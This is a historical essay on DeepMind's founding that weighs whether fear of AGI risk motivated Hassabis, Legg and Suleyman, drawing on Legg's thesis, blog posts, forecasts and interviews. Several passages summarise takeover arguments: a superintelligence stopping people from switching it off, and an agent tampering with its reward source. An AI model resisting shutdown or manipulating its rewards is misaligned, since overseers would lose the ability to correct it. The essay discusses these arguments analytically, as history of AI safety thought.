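# DeepMind's founding and the role of AGI risk in it

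## DeepMind's founding and the dispute over its purpose

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. Their goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do. Google bought the company in January 2014, and it now builds Google's Gemini models under the name Google DeepMind.

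By 2010, a small number of people feared that AGI, or a superintelligence far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This danger is called AGI risk. Legg took it seriously and had written about it before DeepMind existed. Some of DeepMind's first backers belonged to the circle where people discussed it, and when the founders sold the company to Google, they obtained an ethics board to oversee any AGI DeepMind might build. People disagree about how to interpret these facts. Fear of AGI may have been a reason for starting the company, one founder's private conviction, a way to win investors and keep control, or a story that developed later.

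### The three founders

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video-game designer who closed his games studio in 2005 and began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). The journalist Hal Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843, that Hassabis wanted to understand the brain before trying to build AGI. Legg, a New Zealander whom Hassabis met at UCL, had written his doctorate on the mathematics of machine intelligence. Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis and the son of a nurse, cared more about social problems than about theories of intelligence.

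*Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, on the blog Millicosm, contrasts Legg, who talked about radical life extension, and Hassabis, who dreamed of protein folding, with Suleyman, who asked nurses what they needed and learned that it was better pagers. But the pagers seem to come from DeepMind's hospital work, which began in 2016, so they are a poor guide to what Suleyman wanted in 2010.

All three founders still have a stake in how people tell the story. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, warned in September 2026 that AI's abilities must not run ahead of its safety, according to 凤凰网's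 *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. Suleyman runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor.

### AGI and the people who feared it

AI programs in 2010 each did one thing, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. An AGI would do all of these and also read physics papers, write novels and plan investments, to take some of Hodson's examples. There is no agreed definition of AGI. DeepMind now defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, while OpenAI, its younger rival, has defined it as one that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. The difference hardly mattered in 2010, because no program came close to meeting either definition.

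Most researchers avoided the term "artificial general intelligence". The pioneers of the 1950s had hoped for machines that could think about anything. Those hopes collapsed in the 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s, and each time the field lost much of its funding. The next generation worked on narrow tasks where they could measure progress and promise only what they could deliver. Anyone who spoke of general intelligence seemed not to have learned from those failures. Neuron Makers, an anonymous online history written later, claims that no serious person put the phrase in a business plan. It probably exaggerates, but the caution it describes was real. The term was also associated with odd ideas. At the Singularity Summit, the yearly conference where Hassabis spoke in August 2010, Hodson found talks with titles such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies".

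The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hosted that conference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had helped found the small American nonprofit in 2000. Its original name refers to the "singularity", the moment when machines begin to improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow or predict events. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring that moment closer, but within a few years he had come to think it would probably be fatal unless someone prepared for it.

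He argued, roughly, that a machine as good as people at AI research could redesign itself. Each improved version would be better at redesigning, so the next step would come sooner, and a machine of human ability might become a superintelligence before anyone could react. It would then pursue whatever goal its makers had given it. Being intelligent would not make it kind, and a goal that sounded harmless could be ruinous if a very powerful machine took it literally. Almost any goal would also be easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so the machine would have reason to stop people from switching it off. The makers might therefore get only one attempt. The Institute wanted to work out in advance how to build "Friendly AI", its name for AI designed to stay good for people however capable it becomes.

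Each of these steps is open to dispute, and Hodson, for one, regards the whole idea of the singularity as a stack of untested assumptions. But even someone who accepts every step could argue for or against founding a company like DeepMind. If AGI is deadly until someone solves the problem of friendliness, a company that hurries towards it makes things worse. But if AGI is coming anyway, it matters a great deal who gets there first, and a careful person might start a company for that reason. Showing that a founder believed in AGI risk therefore does not establish that he founded the company because of it.

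In this dispute, "safety" means work or rules meant to reduce AGI risk, while "ethics" covers privacy, fairness and similar concerns. DeepMind's own labels do not follow this distinction. The ethics board of the Google sale was supposed to govern AGI, so it counts as a safety measure. The review panel that Suleyman set up for the hospital work dealt with patients' data, so it is not evidence about whether anyone in 2010 feared extinction.

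### From 2009 to the sale

Sources disagree about when DeepMind was founded. Hodson gives 15 November 2010 as the official date, and Neuron Makers gives September. The UK company register largely settles the question. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that the company was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited, and the *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* dates the certificate for its change of name to 15 November. Hodson's date is therefore the day an existing company formally took the DeepMind name. The encyclopedia entry *Google DeepMind*, a copy of Wikipedia's, calls the same day the "official launch", which overstates a change of name.

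DeepMind's legal founding date is 23 September 2010, but its three founders may have had nothing to do with the company that day. Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists as the first director Tom Pickthorn, a solicitor with the same Cambridge address as the firm that acted as company secretary. The company's numbered name and its having a lawyer as sole director suggest that it was a shell company, the kind that law firms register in advance and hand over to a client. Hassabis became a director only on 7 December, the day Suleyman took over as secretary. The founders' project was older than the company, since Hassabis had shown the name DeepMind on a slide in August.

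| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About mid-2009 | Hassabis begins trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit | Hodson |
| August 2010 | Hassabis speaks at the Summit, and the name DeepMind appears in public for the first time | Hodson |
| 23 September 2010 | Friars 2022 Limited comes into existence | Companies House |
| 15 November 2010 | The company takes the name DeepMind Technologies Limited | Companies House |
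| 7 December 2010 | Hassabis becomes a director and Suleyman company secretary | Companies House |
| 23 February 2011 | Luke Nosek, a venture capitalist and partner of the investor Peter Thiel, joins the board | Companies House |
| 23 December 2011 | Legg, Suleyman and the investor Jaan Tallinn join the board | Companies House |
| 2013 | Hassabis spends much of the year negotiating with Google | Hodson |
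| December 2013 | DeepMind shows a program that has learned to play Atari video games | *Book Review* |
| 24 January 2014 | The founders leave the board as Google's people take their places | Companies House |

The company also issued new shares on 22 December 2010, 25 February 2011 (two days after Nosek's appointment) and 28 December 2011 (five days after Tallinn's), according to Companies House filings. The timing is consistent with investors taking board seats when they bought shares, but the list of filings does not name the buyers. Hodson gives the company's sale price as $600 million, while eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026) gives $650 million, citing reports from the time.

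The company register doesn't reliably show who had influence. It lists no office for Legg in the first year, yet nobody doubts that he was a founder and helped choose what the company worked on.

### Five explanations

Participants, journalists and critics have explained the founding in five main ways.

- Safety was there from the start. The founders expected AGI, thought it might be catastrophic, and set up DeepMind so that careful people would be the ones to build it.
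- The aim was scientific. Hassabis wanted AGI as an instrument for understanding nature and curing disease, and only Legg put the risk first.
- Talk of safety was useful. It appealed to rich investors who worried about AGI, and later it gave the founders an argument for keeping control of their technology after they had sold the company.
- DeepMind was an unintended product of the movement that warned about AGI. By insisting that AGI was possible and momentous, and by bringing the founders together with Thiel's money, the movement helped to start the race it feared.
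- There was no common purpose. Each founder wanted something different from the company, and AGI was a goal broad enough for all of them.

These accounts overlap more than their advocates tend to allow. The claim about the unintended product concerns causes and effects, so it could be true whatever the founders intended. A founder can also be sincere about a danger and notice that sincerity appeals to investors. The main conflict is over whether fear of AGI motivated Hassabis in 2010. He led the company, raised its money and negotiated its sale, so if it did, safety has a good claim to be a founding purpose. The claim is much weaker if only Legg was motivated by that fear.

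### What would count as evidence

The two fullest accounts of DeepMind rely largely on people's later recollections. Hodson spoke to 25 sources, most of them anonymous, but Hassabis refused to be a source. For *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) talked with Hassabis for over thirty hours and also drew on critics, including Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis. The Wire's review of the book, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know*, puts Mallaby's total number of sources at more than a hundred. Almost all of the testimony in the two accounts dates from years when AGI risk had become a public issue and the founders had reputations to protect.

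People tend to remember the past in ways that suit the present, and DeepMind and Hassabis now have reasons to describe the company's founding in particular ways. When Hodson asked about the ethics board in 2019, DeepMind replied that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days". In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), a dialogue in which a senior Google executive asked the questions, Hassabis described himself as "always driven" by a wish to understand the world. The company's reply supports the view that safety was a concern from the start, while Hassabis's remark supports the view that the purpose was scientific. Both may be accurate, but a company under scrutiny and a scientist with a Nobel Prize would probably say these things whether or not they were true in 2010.

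Recollections can also be hard to date. *Book review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" and yet imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded centre to build a safe superintelligence. This is strong evidence that safety was a founding purpose if Hassabis had the plan in 2010, but if he formed it in 2013 or 2015, it shows only his later thinking. Mallaby reports only that the idea came up in conversation "periodically".

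Documents, talks and reports from the time of the events avoid this problem, because nobody could adjust a slide from August 2010 to suit the politics of 2026. But people write and speak for an audience. A founder who warns about AGI in front of investors who already fear it risks nothing and may gain a good deal. Silence about AGI risk in a talk to ordinary scientists is just as hard to interpret, since a founder who already sounded eccentric had reason to leave out the most eccentric part. The most informative early documents would be those not written to impress anyone, such as a private business plan, letters between the founders, or something Legg wrote before there was a company to promote.

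Hiring and spending are harder to fake than statements of purpose. If safety was central, some of the first employees should have worked on it, or the founders should at least have set aside money for it before outsiders demanded it. DeepMind's early funding came to about £2 million, by Hodson's figure, so it could hardly have run a large safety department. One safety researcher in a staff of ten would be stronger evidence than a whole team hired after Google began funding the company.

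The strongest evidence that a founder cares about safety is that he gives up something for it, such as a higher offer, an earlier result or some of his own authority, because this shows that he values safety more than what he gave up. But such a choice may also serve his own interests. Terms that kept AGI out of Google's sole control would protect the public if Google were reckless, but they would also leave the founders in charge of their own laboratory, which Hassabis wanted anyway. A term that bound the founders as tightly as it bound Google would be much better evidence of concern for safety.

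## Shane Legg's early writing on AGI and its dangers

Legg began writing about AGI and its dangers well before DeepMind existed, but some of his early texts date from close to its founding or after it. He finished his thesis in 2008. His 2009 blog posts and talk date from the months when Hassabis was already trying to get into the Singularity Summit. He gave his best-known interview in June 2011, when the company was nine months old and Thiel's partner Luke Nosek sat on its board.

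### The term AGI and a measure of intelligence

Before his doctorate, Legg worked for Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher and entrepreneur. Around 2002, Goertzel and a colleague were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for other ideas, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the phrase, but he found nothing better and began to use it widely. He told the story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a blog post from August 2011.

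Goertzel was recalling this nine years after the event, but he was crediting someone else, which makes him easier to believe. His account also fits the short biography in The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence*, an announcement of a talk Legg gave in 2009. According to the biography, which does not name Goertzel, Legg worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, until he returned to university in 2003. Legg was not the first to use the phrase. Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, for machines that could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Legg seems to have come up with the term independently, and Goertzel, who spread it, learned of Gubrud's use only years later.

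Legg wrote his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), at the University of Lugano under Marcus Hutter. Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to behave as well as any general agent could, given infinite computing power. Legg wanted to turn the theory round and use it to define intelligence. He and Hutter had surveyed some 70 informal definitions, by the count in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a follow-up paper. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The thesis turns that phrase into a formula, which also appears in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg's earlier paper with Hutter:

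Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that takes in observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which supplies the observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
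- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The measure gives more weight to simple environments because Legg wanted it to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

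Suppose there are only two environments. One is a pattern game with a 3-bit program, so its weight is 1/8. The other is a chess-like game with a 10-bit program, so its weight is 1/1,024. (Real programs would be far longer.) A specialist agent plays the chess-like game perfectly but can do nothing else. A learner masters most of the pattern game but plays the chess-like game poorly.

| Agent | Reward in the pattern game (weight 1/8) | Reward in the chess-like game (weight 1/1,024) | Υ |
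|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.001 = 0.001 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1125 + 0.0001 = 0.1126 |

The learner scores about 115 times as high as the specialist. Legg drew the same comparison with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scores lower than an agent that can only learn to predict endless rows of zeros or ones. He admitted that this was counterintuitive, but he wanted to measure generality, and Deep Blue had none. The measure is a definition rather than a usable test, because no program can compute K for every environment.

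The formula doesn't account for whether the agent's goals are good for people. In Legg's framework, the goal is part of the environment, which gives the rewards, and E includes every goal that a computer could score. The example could include two more environments, each with a 10-bit program, in which the agent runs a town's water supply. One rewards the agent for each person who stays healthy, and the other for each person who falls ill. An agent that excels at both gains 2/1,024. An agent that excels at the first but refuses to poison anyone gains only 1/1,024, so it counts as less intelligent by this measure.

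A machine could therefore reach the highest possible score and still be a disaster for people. This is not a mistake in the formula, since Legg was trying to measure ability. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* states the general principle that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Legg came close to the problem twice. When critics objected that his agents could not choose their own goals, he replied that this was probably a good idea, because "we want to be the ones defining" what the machine is for. He also noticed that an agent in control of its own rewards could simply give itself the maximum forever, like a person with a perfect drug. He dealt with this by placing the rewards outside the agent, which works in a definition but may not work for a machine clever enough to interfere with their source.

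### What the thesis says about danger

In the last chapter, Legg asked whether anyone could build a superintelligence and whether anyone should. He had not published any of this discussion before, and he described the topic as "almost taboo" among researchers.

Legg began with the physical limits of the brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts. A large supercomputer of the time filled a room and drew 10 megawatts. Signals travel along a nerve fibre at up to 75 metres a second, compared with 300 million in a microchip's wiring. If the brain is a machine, he argued, it is certainly not the most intelligent machine that could exist. He then considered three ways to build a better one: scaling AIXI down until it ran on real computers, simulating the brain, and evolving intelligent agents inside a computer. He claimed only that it was not obvious they would all fail.

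That was enough for his argument, because the stakes were so high. He expected that once someone had demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a much larger and more powerful machine would soon follow. This could set off the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky feared, which the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Legg quoted Good's remark that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The omission probably means little, because Legg went straight on to discuss the danger himself.

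Legg thought that superintelligence could bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He wrote that moral and social thinking usually lags behind technology, and that people had debated even racial and gender equality for centuries. If researchers waited until AGI looked likely, he argued, it would be too late to think the matter through. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on the problem, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. He listed Peter Thiel, who would later back DeepMind, among the speakers at the Institute's 2007 conference.

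The chapter is good evidence that Legg sincerely believed in AGI risk at least two years before DeepMind existed. He had little to gain professionally from writing about it, and his warning is careful and hedged. After completing his doctorate, he won a $10,000 prize that carried the Singularity Institute's name, so he may have known that people there would like the thesis, but a wish to please them hardly explains four years of work in the same field.

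Legg's early writing is much stronger evidence that he believed AGI could be dangerous than that this belief led him to start a company. He titled the final section of his doctoral thesis "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" and didn't answer yes or no. He wrote that "power amplifies intention," and thought that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring an age of prosperity.

Legg was clearer about his own hopes in *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated conversation with Jonathan Despres from after the thesis. When Despres asked what he would love to accomplish before he died, Legg answered: "Invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place." He also wanted to make a significant contribution to AI safety, but thought the problem so tricky that he was "not expecting much". He mentioned no plan for a company and thought he might end up applying machine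 learning to finance. His answers count against the view that he went into AGI mainly to protect people from it. They don't suggest that he was playing on fears of AGI either, since he was openly pessimistic about what he could do for safety.

### Build first, make it safe later

In his August 2009 blog post *Funding safe AGI*, Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute's approach. As he understood it from the outside, the Institute thought AGI was so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project could hope to produce a safe one, and that the project would have to aim for a design it could prove correct. Legg thought this would almost certainly fail, and compared it to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that".

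Legg wanted a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones with new ideas. It would also develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, it would shift its focus to making that team's design as safe as possible.

Spreading the money made sense because nobody knew in 2009 which approach would lead to AGI. A single project would probably choose the wrong one, and requiring proof would rule out many of the designs most likely to work. Legg's thesis may have added to his doubts about proof. It showed that very general prediction algorithms must be complex, and that mathematical analysis of them is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which restricts what any formal system can prove. That result concerns how well machines predict,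 not whether they are safe, but someone who had spent years on it might well doubt that anyone would prove an AGI safe before building one.

The case for leaving safety until later is more doubtful, because it assumes that people can make a design safe after it has started to work. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that the Institute's leaders rejected that assumption. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, compared safe AGI to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about how a system will behave choose a very different architecture from those who just want to solve a problem efficiently. Muehlhauser expected the quickest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge", a patchwork of whatever worked. If he was right, Legg's parent organisation would tend to pick a winner that nobody could make safe, because it would keep dropping slower, more careful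 teams.

The parent organisation would also have to recognise serious progress and then persuade the leading team to slow down when that team had most to gain from carrying on. If rivals were close behind, slowing down might let one of them finish first. These problems don't show that the Institute's plan was better. A project that insists on proof may never finish, and its proof would protect nobody if someone else built AGI first. The disagreement depends on how far researchers can get with safety before they know what an AGI looks like, which neither side could know in 2009.

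### The Halloween talk

Legg took up the timing problem again on 31 October 2009, in a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The hosts were the UK's transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology. David Wood, who looked for speakers for the group, described the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009). Legg gave other talks on such subjects around this time, and Hassabis came across his ideas through a lecture.

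Legg spent most of the two hours on the science. He described MC-AIXI, a cut-down version of AIXI that ran on ordinary computers. It had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple Pac-Man without any built-in strategy for them. The last of his 43 slides was a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, which began with three assumptions:

- Desktop computers that perform a million billion calculations a second would be widely available.
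- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and reproduce deep belief networks, a kind of many-layered neural network.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

He concluded that many research groups would be working on AGI modelled on the brain, and that some would get promising results and be allowed to use the biggest supercomputers, about a thousand times faster than the desktop machines. The slide ended with the problem that there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

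Wood admitted that it might be unfair to focus on the last slide. Still, he published his account almost immediately after the talk, and the talk's announcement had included the question of whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. Legg was clearly raising the danger in public in 2009, although to an audience unusually willing to hear about it.

Wood considered two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which he thought very hard because so many groups worked independently. The other was to find reasons to believe that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. He did not suggest that worried people should build AGI themselves. Dirk Bruere commented under the post that researchers could probably create Friendly AI only once they understood AGI, which was "possibly too late". Legg would soon say something similar about the need to understand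 AGI first.

### Legg's forecasts

Legg predicted when AGI would arrive that December in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his yearly review of predictions. He thought the most likely single year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, as he had been predicting for a decade. The average of his forecast was later, 2028, because he saw a fair chance that AGI would not arrive until the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

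He no longer saw computing power as the main obstacle. Leading neuroscientists had told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. The cortex was harder to understand, and he did not expect neuroscientists to work it out soon, but he guessed that machine-learning methods could do its job within ten years.

These dates were early even among enthusiasts. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, reports that 21 people surveyed at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation. That is a different milestone, so the comparison is rough. In the comments on Legg's post, Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk, asked how he could be so confident when others with similar knowledge disagreed, such as Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. "Let's hope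 that he's right," Legg replied, which suggests he hoped AGI would take longer than he expected. But he added that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI, so he does not seem to have taken the objection very seriously.

In December 2011 Legg left the forecast unchanged and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Some readers later thought that DeepMind's 2022 model Gato roughly matched this description, about three years late.

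The year Legg thought most likely has now passed, and he does not seem to think that AGI has arrived. In November 2026 Digg reported, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, that he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. "Minimal AGI" may not be exactly what he meant by human-level AGI in 2009, but his central estimate has barely moved in seventeen years. So when he helped found DeepMind, he expected AGI within about two decades, soon enough for a new company to play a part in it.

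### The 2011 interview

In June 2011 Legg answered questions for LessWrong, a forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers gathered. The interviewer was emailing AI experts to find out how seriously they took the risks. He introduced Legg as a computer scientist who had worked on AIXI and did not mention DeepMind.

Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. The middle of this forecast matches his 2009 one, but the late end is more cautious. In 2009 he had given at least a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036.

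The interviewer also asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg answered that extinction would probably happen eventually, and that technology would likely play a part. But he said there was a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. The question was about badly built AI, so this may not have been his estimate for AI in general. Even so, he named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

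Legg was less sure than Yudkowsky that a machine would rapidly improve itself. He thought that the people who built a human-level AGI would probably scale it up beyond human ability themselves, and that it would be likely to start improving itself only after that. Its self-improvement might be very fast, or it might prove impossible. This matters for his view of safety because people who do the scaling up may have some time to study the machine before it surpasses them.

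The interviewer then asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to build AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and asked how they could make something safe if they did not properly understand it. He thought they could usefully address some theoretical questions, but that any abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

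Legg had made the same argument in *Funding safe AGI*, before DeepMind existed. Now he was helping to run a company that was trying to build the thing he said people needed to understand, so the argument suited him. One reader objected that understanding AGI is not the same as building it. Researchers could study a range of possible designs, check which were safe and only then start to build. Legg's answer does not address this objection, because it shows that safety research needs some knowledge of how AGI will work, but not that the knowledge has to come from a company racing to build it.

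Legg also thought that far too few people were aware of the risk, but he worried that by the time mainstream researchers took it seriously, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He thought the problem needed much more money, but that money alone was unlikely to help much and might make things worse. He considered culture the bigger obstacle, because serious study of the risks would stay on the fringe until people took more seriously the idea of AGI in their own lifetimes.

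Finally, the interviewer asked for a milestone that would suggest that human-level AI was within five years. Legg proposed a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and apply what it learned in one game to another. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, was working towards this milestone, and two and a half years after the interview it showed an Atari program that had achieved part of it.

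### How later writers quoted him

After the sale to Google, a press article about the company's internal AI committee claimed that Legg thought his own team's advances could cause human extinction. As evidence, it quoted his sentence saying that extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. By leaving out his next sentence, which distinguished between one year and a million years, and his estimate of 5% to 50%, the article presented a remark about the very long run as a prediction about DeepMind.

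Legg's full answer is still alarming, though. He thought there might be a 50% chance that everyone would die within a year of someone achieving his goal, and even 5% would be cause for alarm. Although the article misreported what he had said, it was right that he thought AI could cause human extinction.

*Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, contains a smaller distortion. It says Legg has said "in interviews" that superintelligent AI will be something approaching absolute power. The phrase comes from his thesis, where he wrote that if there is ever to be anything like absolute power, a superintelligent machine would come close. The meaning is similar, but the source matters for the history because a remark in an interview could be read as a company founder talking to the press, whereas Legg wrote the original in 2008, when he had no company.

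### A reason to found an AGI company?

On their face, Legg's texts are an argument against founding DeepMind. He expected AGI by about 2028, saw no sign that a theory of Friendly AI would be ready by then, and thought extinction might follow. He hoped his dates were too early. A company that brought AGI closer would leave even less time for the safety work he wanted.

But Legg also expected many groups to pursue AGI whatever he did. If so, a careful person might do more good inside a leading laboratory than outside it. This is true only if the laboratory helps safety more than it harms it by speeding everyone up, which depends on whether it would slow down and turn to safety when it needed to.

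In *Funding safe AGI*, Legg left it to a parent organisation to decide when a team's work had become dangerous enough to change course, and that organisation could move its money to other teams. DeepMind was a single team with no such parent in 2010. Its founders would have to make the decision themselves, with investors who had paid for progress. Legg's plan is therefore a better argument for a fund that backs several laboratories than for the company he helped to start.

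Fear was probably not Legg's only reason for wanting to build AGI. He had told Despres that he would love to invent a powerful AGI, and he could do so with a clear conscience because he saw building AGI as part of learning how to control it. That doesn't make his view of safety insincere or wrong, but the texts explain why he thought he could build AGI responsibly more fully than why he wanted to build it.

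## What drew Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman together

Legg had an argument for building AGI, but in 2009 he had no means to build it. He was a junior researcher at UCL, living on a research grant. Hassabis, who was finishing his doctorate there, had already founded a company, run it for seven years and closed it. Suleyman had no post at UCL and no scientific training, and came to the project through Hassabis's family.

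### Hassabis before DeepMind

Hassabis grew up in north London without much money. His father sold toys out of a battered Volkswagen, and his mother had lived for a time as an orphan on the streets of Singapore, according to Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. He learned chess at four, and by 13 he was the second-best player in the world for his age. But at 12, after resigning a gruelling game at a tournament in Liechtenstein, he had looked round at a hall full of brilliant people and decided that they were wasting their time on chess, according to the retelling in Millicosm's *Book Review*.

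As a teenager, Hassabis programmed Theme Park, a game about running an amusement park, which sold millions of copies. His boss then offered him a cheque worth more than a million dollars in today's money to skip university. Mallaby said at a 2026 event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis chose computer science at Cambridge instead. This choice is better evidence of a scientific motive than anything he has said since, because he gave up money to learn, though he may have expected to earn it again later.

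It is harder to tell when Hassabis settled on AGI. In 1997, soon after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. Charles Matthews, who taught him Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis at 20 already knew what he needed in place before he went into AI. Matthews believes Hassabis founded his games studio, Elixir, in 1998 simply to get management experience.

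It is hard to believe that Hassabis wanted only management practice from Elixir. Its main game, Republic: The Revolution, was meant to simulate a whole Eastern European country with about a million citizens, each with beliefs and a daily routine. The version released in 2003 had a single city. Hassabis's engineers had learned that he would not accept "no", so they promised things they could not build. Someone who only wanted to practice management would have chosen an easier game. Hassabis more likely hoped that games would themselves lead to better AI, and gave up on that route when Elixir failed. Edge's *Demis Hassabis*, a short biography from after the sale to Google, describes this period as "leading successful technology startups", even though Elixir failed.

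Hassabis's time at Elixir also gives a reason to be cautious about people's memories of him in 2010. His colleagues there called him "the Jedi" because he could look at them and make them believe what he said. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that when a demonstration of the game crashed at a major industry festival, Hassabis told such a good story that he got the money anyway. Someone that persuasive may well have described DeepMind differently to each listener, so what recruits and investors remember of his purpose may be mainly what they wanted to hear.

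Writing rules for game characters had convinced Hassabis that hand-written rules would never produce powerful AI. In 2005 he began a doctorate on memory and imagination to find out how the brain produces intelligence. One of his papers showed that people with amnesia also struggle to imagine new experiences, which suggests that the brain uses the same machinery to remember and to imagine. This was useful to someone planning an AGI, because a machine that could recombine its memories could try out an action in imagination before risking it. Australian researchers questioned his doctoral findings in 2018, but by then the findings had shaped his approach.

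### What Hassabis wanted, and when he first mentions danger

In his conversations with Mallaby, Hassabis describes AGI almost as a religious calling. He says that when he sits at his desk at two in the morning, he feels reality "screaming" at him, trying to tell him something. Knowles finds the religious language overblown and thinks it distracts from a remarkable human life. But the basic wish to understand reality is plausible, because it fits the cheque Hassabis refused and the years he spent on a doctorate. It also fits Nolan's report that in August 2026 he gave up running DeepMind and said he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

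Hassabis also wanted to influence the fate of humanity. During his doctorate he read *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's 1985 novel about a small, brilliant boy whom the army sends to a space station and trains to save humanity from aliens. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that someone had written a book about him.

The two reviewers of Mallaby's biography read this differently. On LessWrong, *Book Review* interprets it as a wish for a pivotal role in a meeting between two groups of intelligences, presumably people and machines, and sees a conflict between this ambition and Hassabis's wish to be a pure scientist. The Millicosm reviewer focuses more on Ender as the leader of a team of prodigies, and thinks Hassabis missed the part of the novel about keeping such a team going.

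Hassabis saw himself in the hero of *Ender's Game*, which is decent evidence that he had a sense of mission before DeepMind but weak evidence that he feared what he planned to build. On the LessWrong reading, it would be an early sign that he worried about AGI, but the plot is an awkward match. Ender defends humanity from a danger that already exists, whereas Hassabis would have to create the machines himself. At the end of the novel, Ender wipes out the aliens while believing that he is playing a training game. That could serve as a warning to any gifted games player who builds powerful technology, but nothing suggests that Hassabis took it that way at the time. As a chess prodigy who had sat through ten-hour tournaments, he had simpler reasons to identify with Ender.

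Hassabis's own recorded words about danger come later. Most mentions of AGI risk that can be dated to DeepMind's first years come from accounts Mallaby heard long afterwards. In one, Hassabis told Elon Musk that an AI could build its own rocket and follow people to Mars. They had met because Thiel funded both of them, so this conversation took place after DeepMind had started. In another, Hassabis recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing near DeepMind's first office. He told Mallaby that the location was perfect "because we are the new Manhattan Project".

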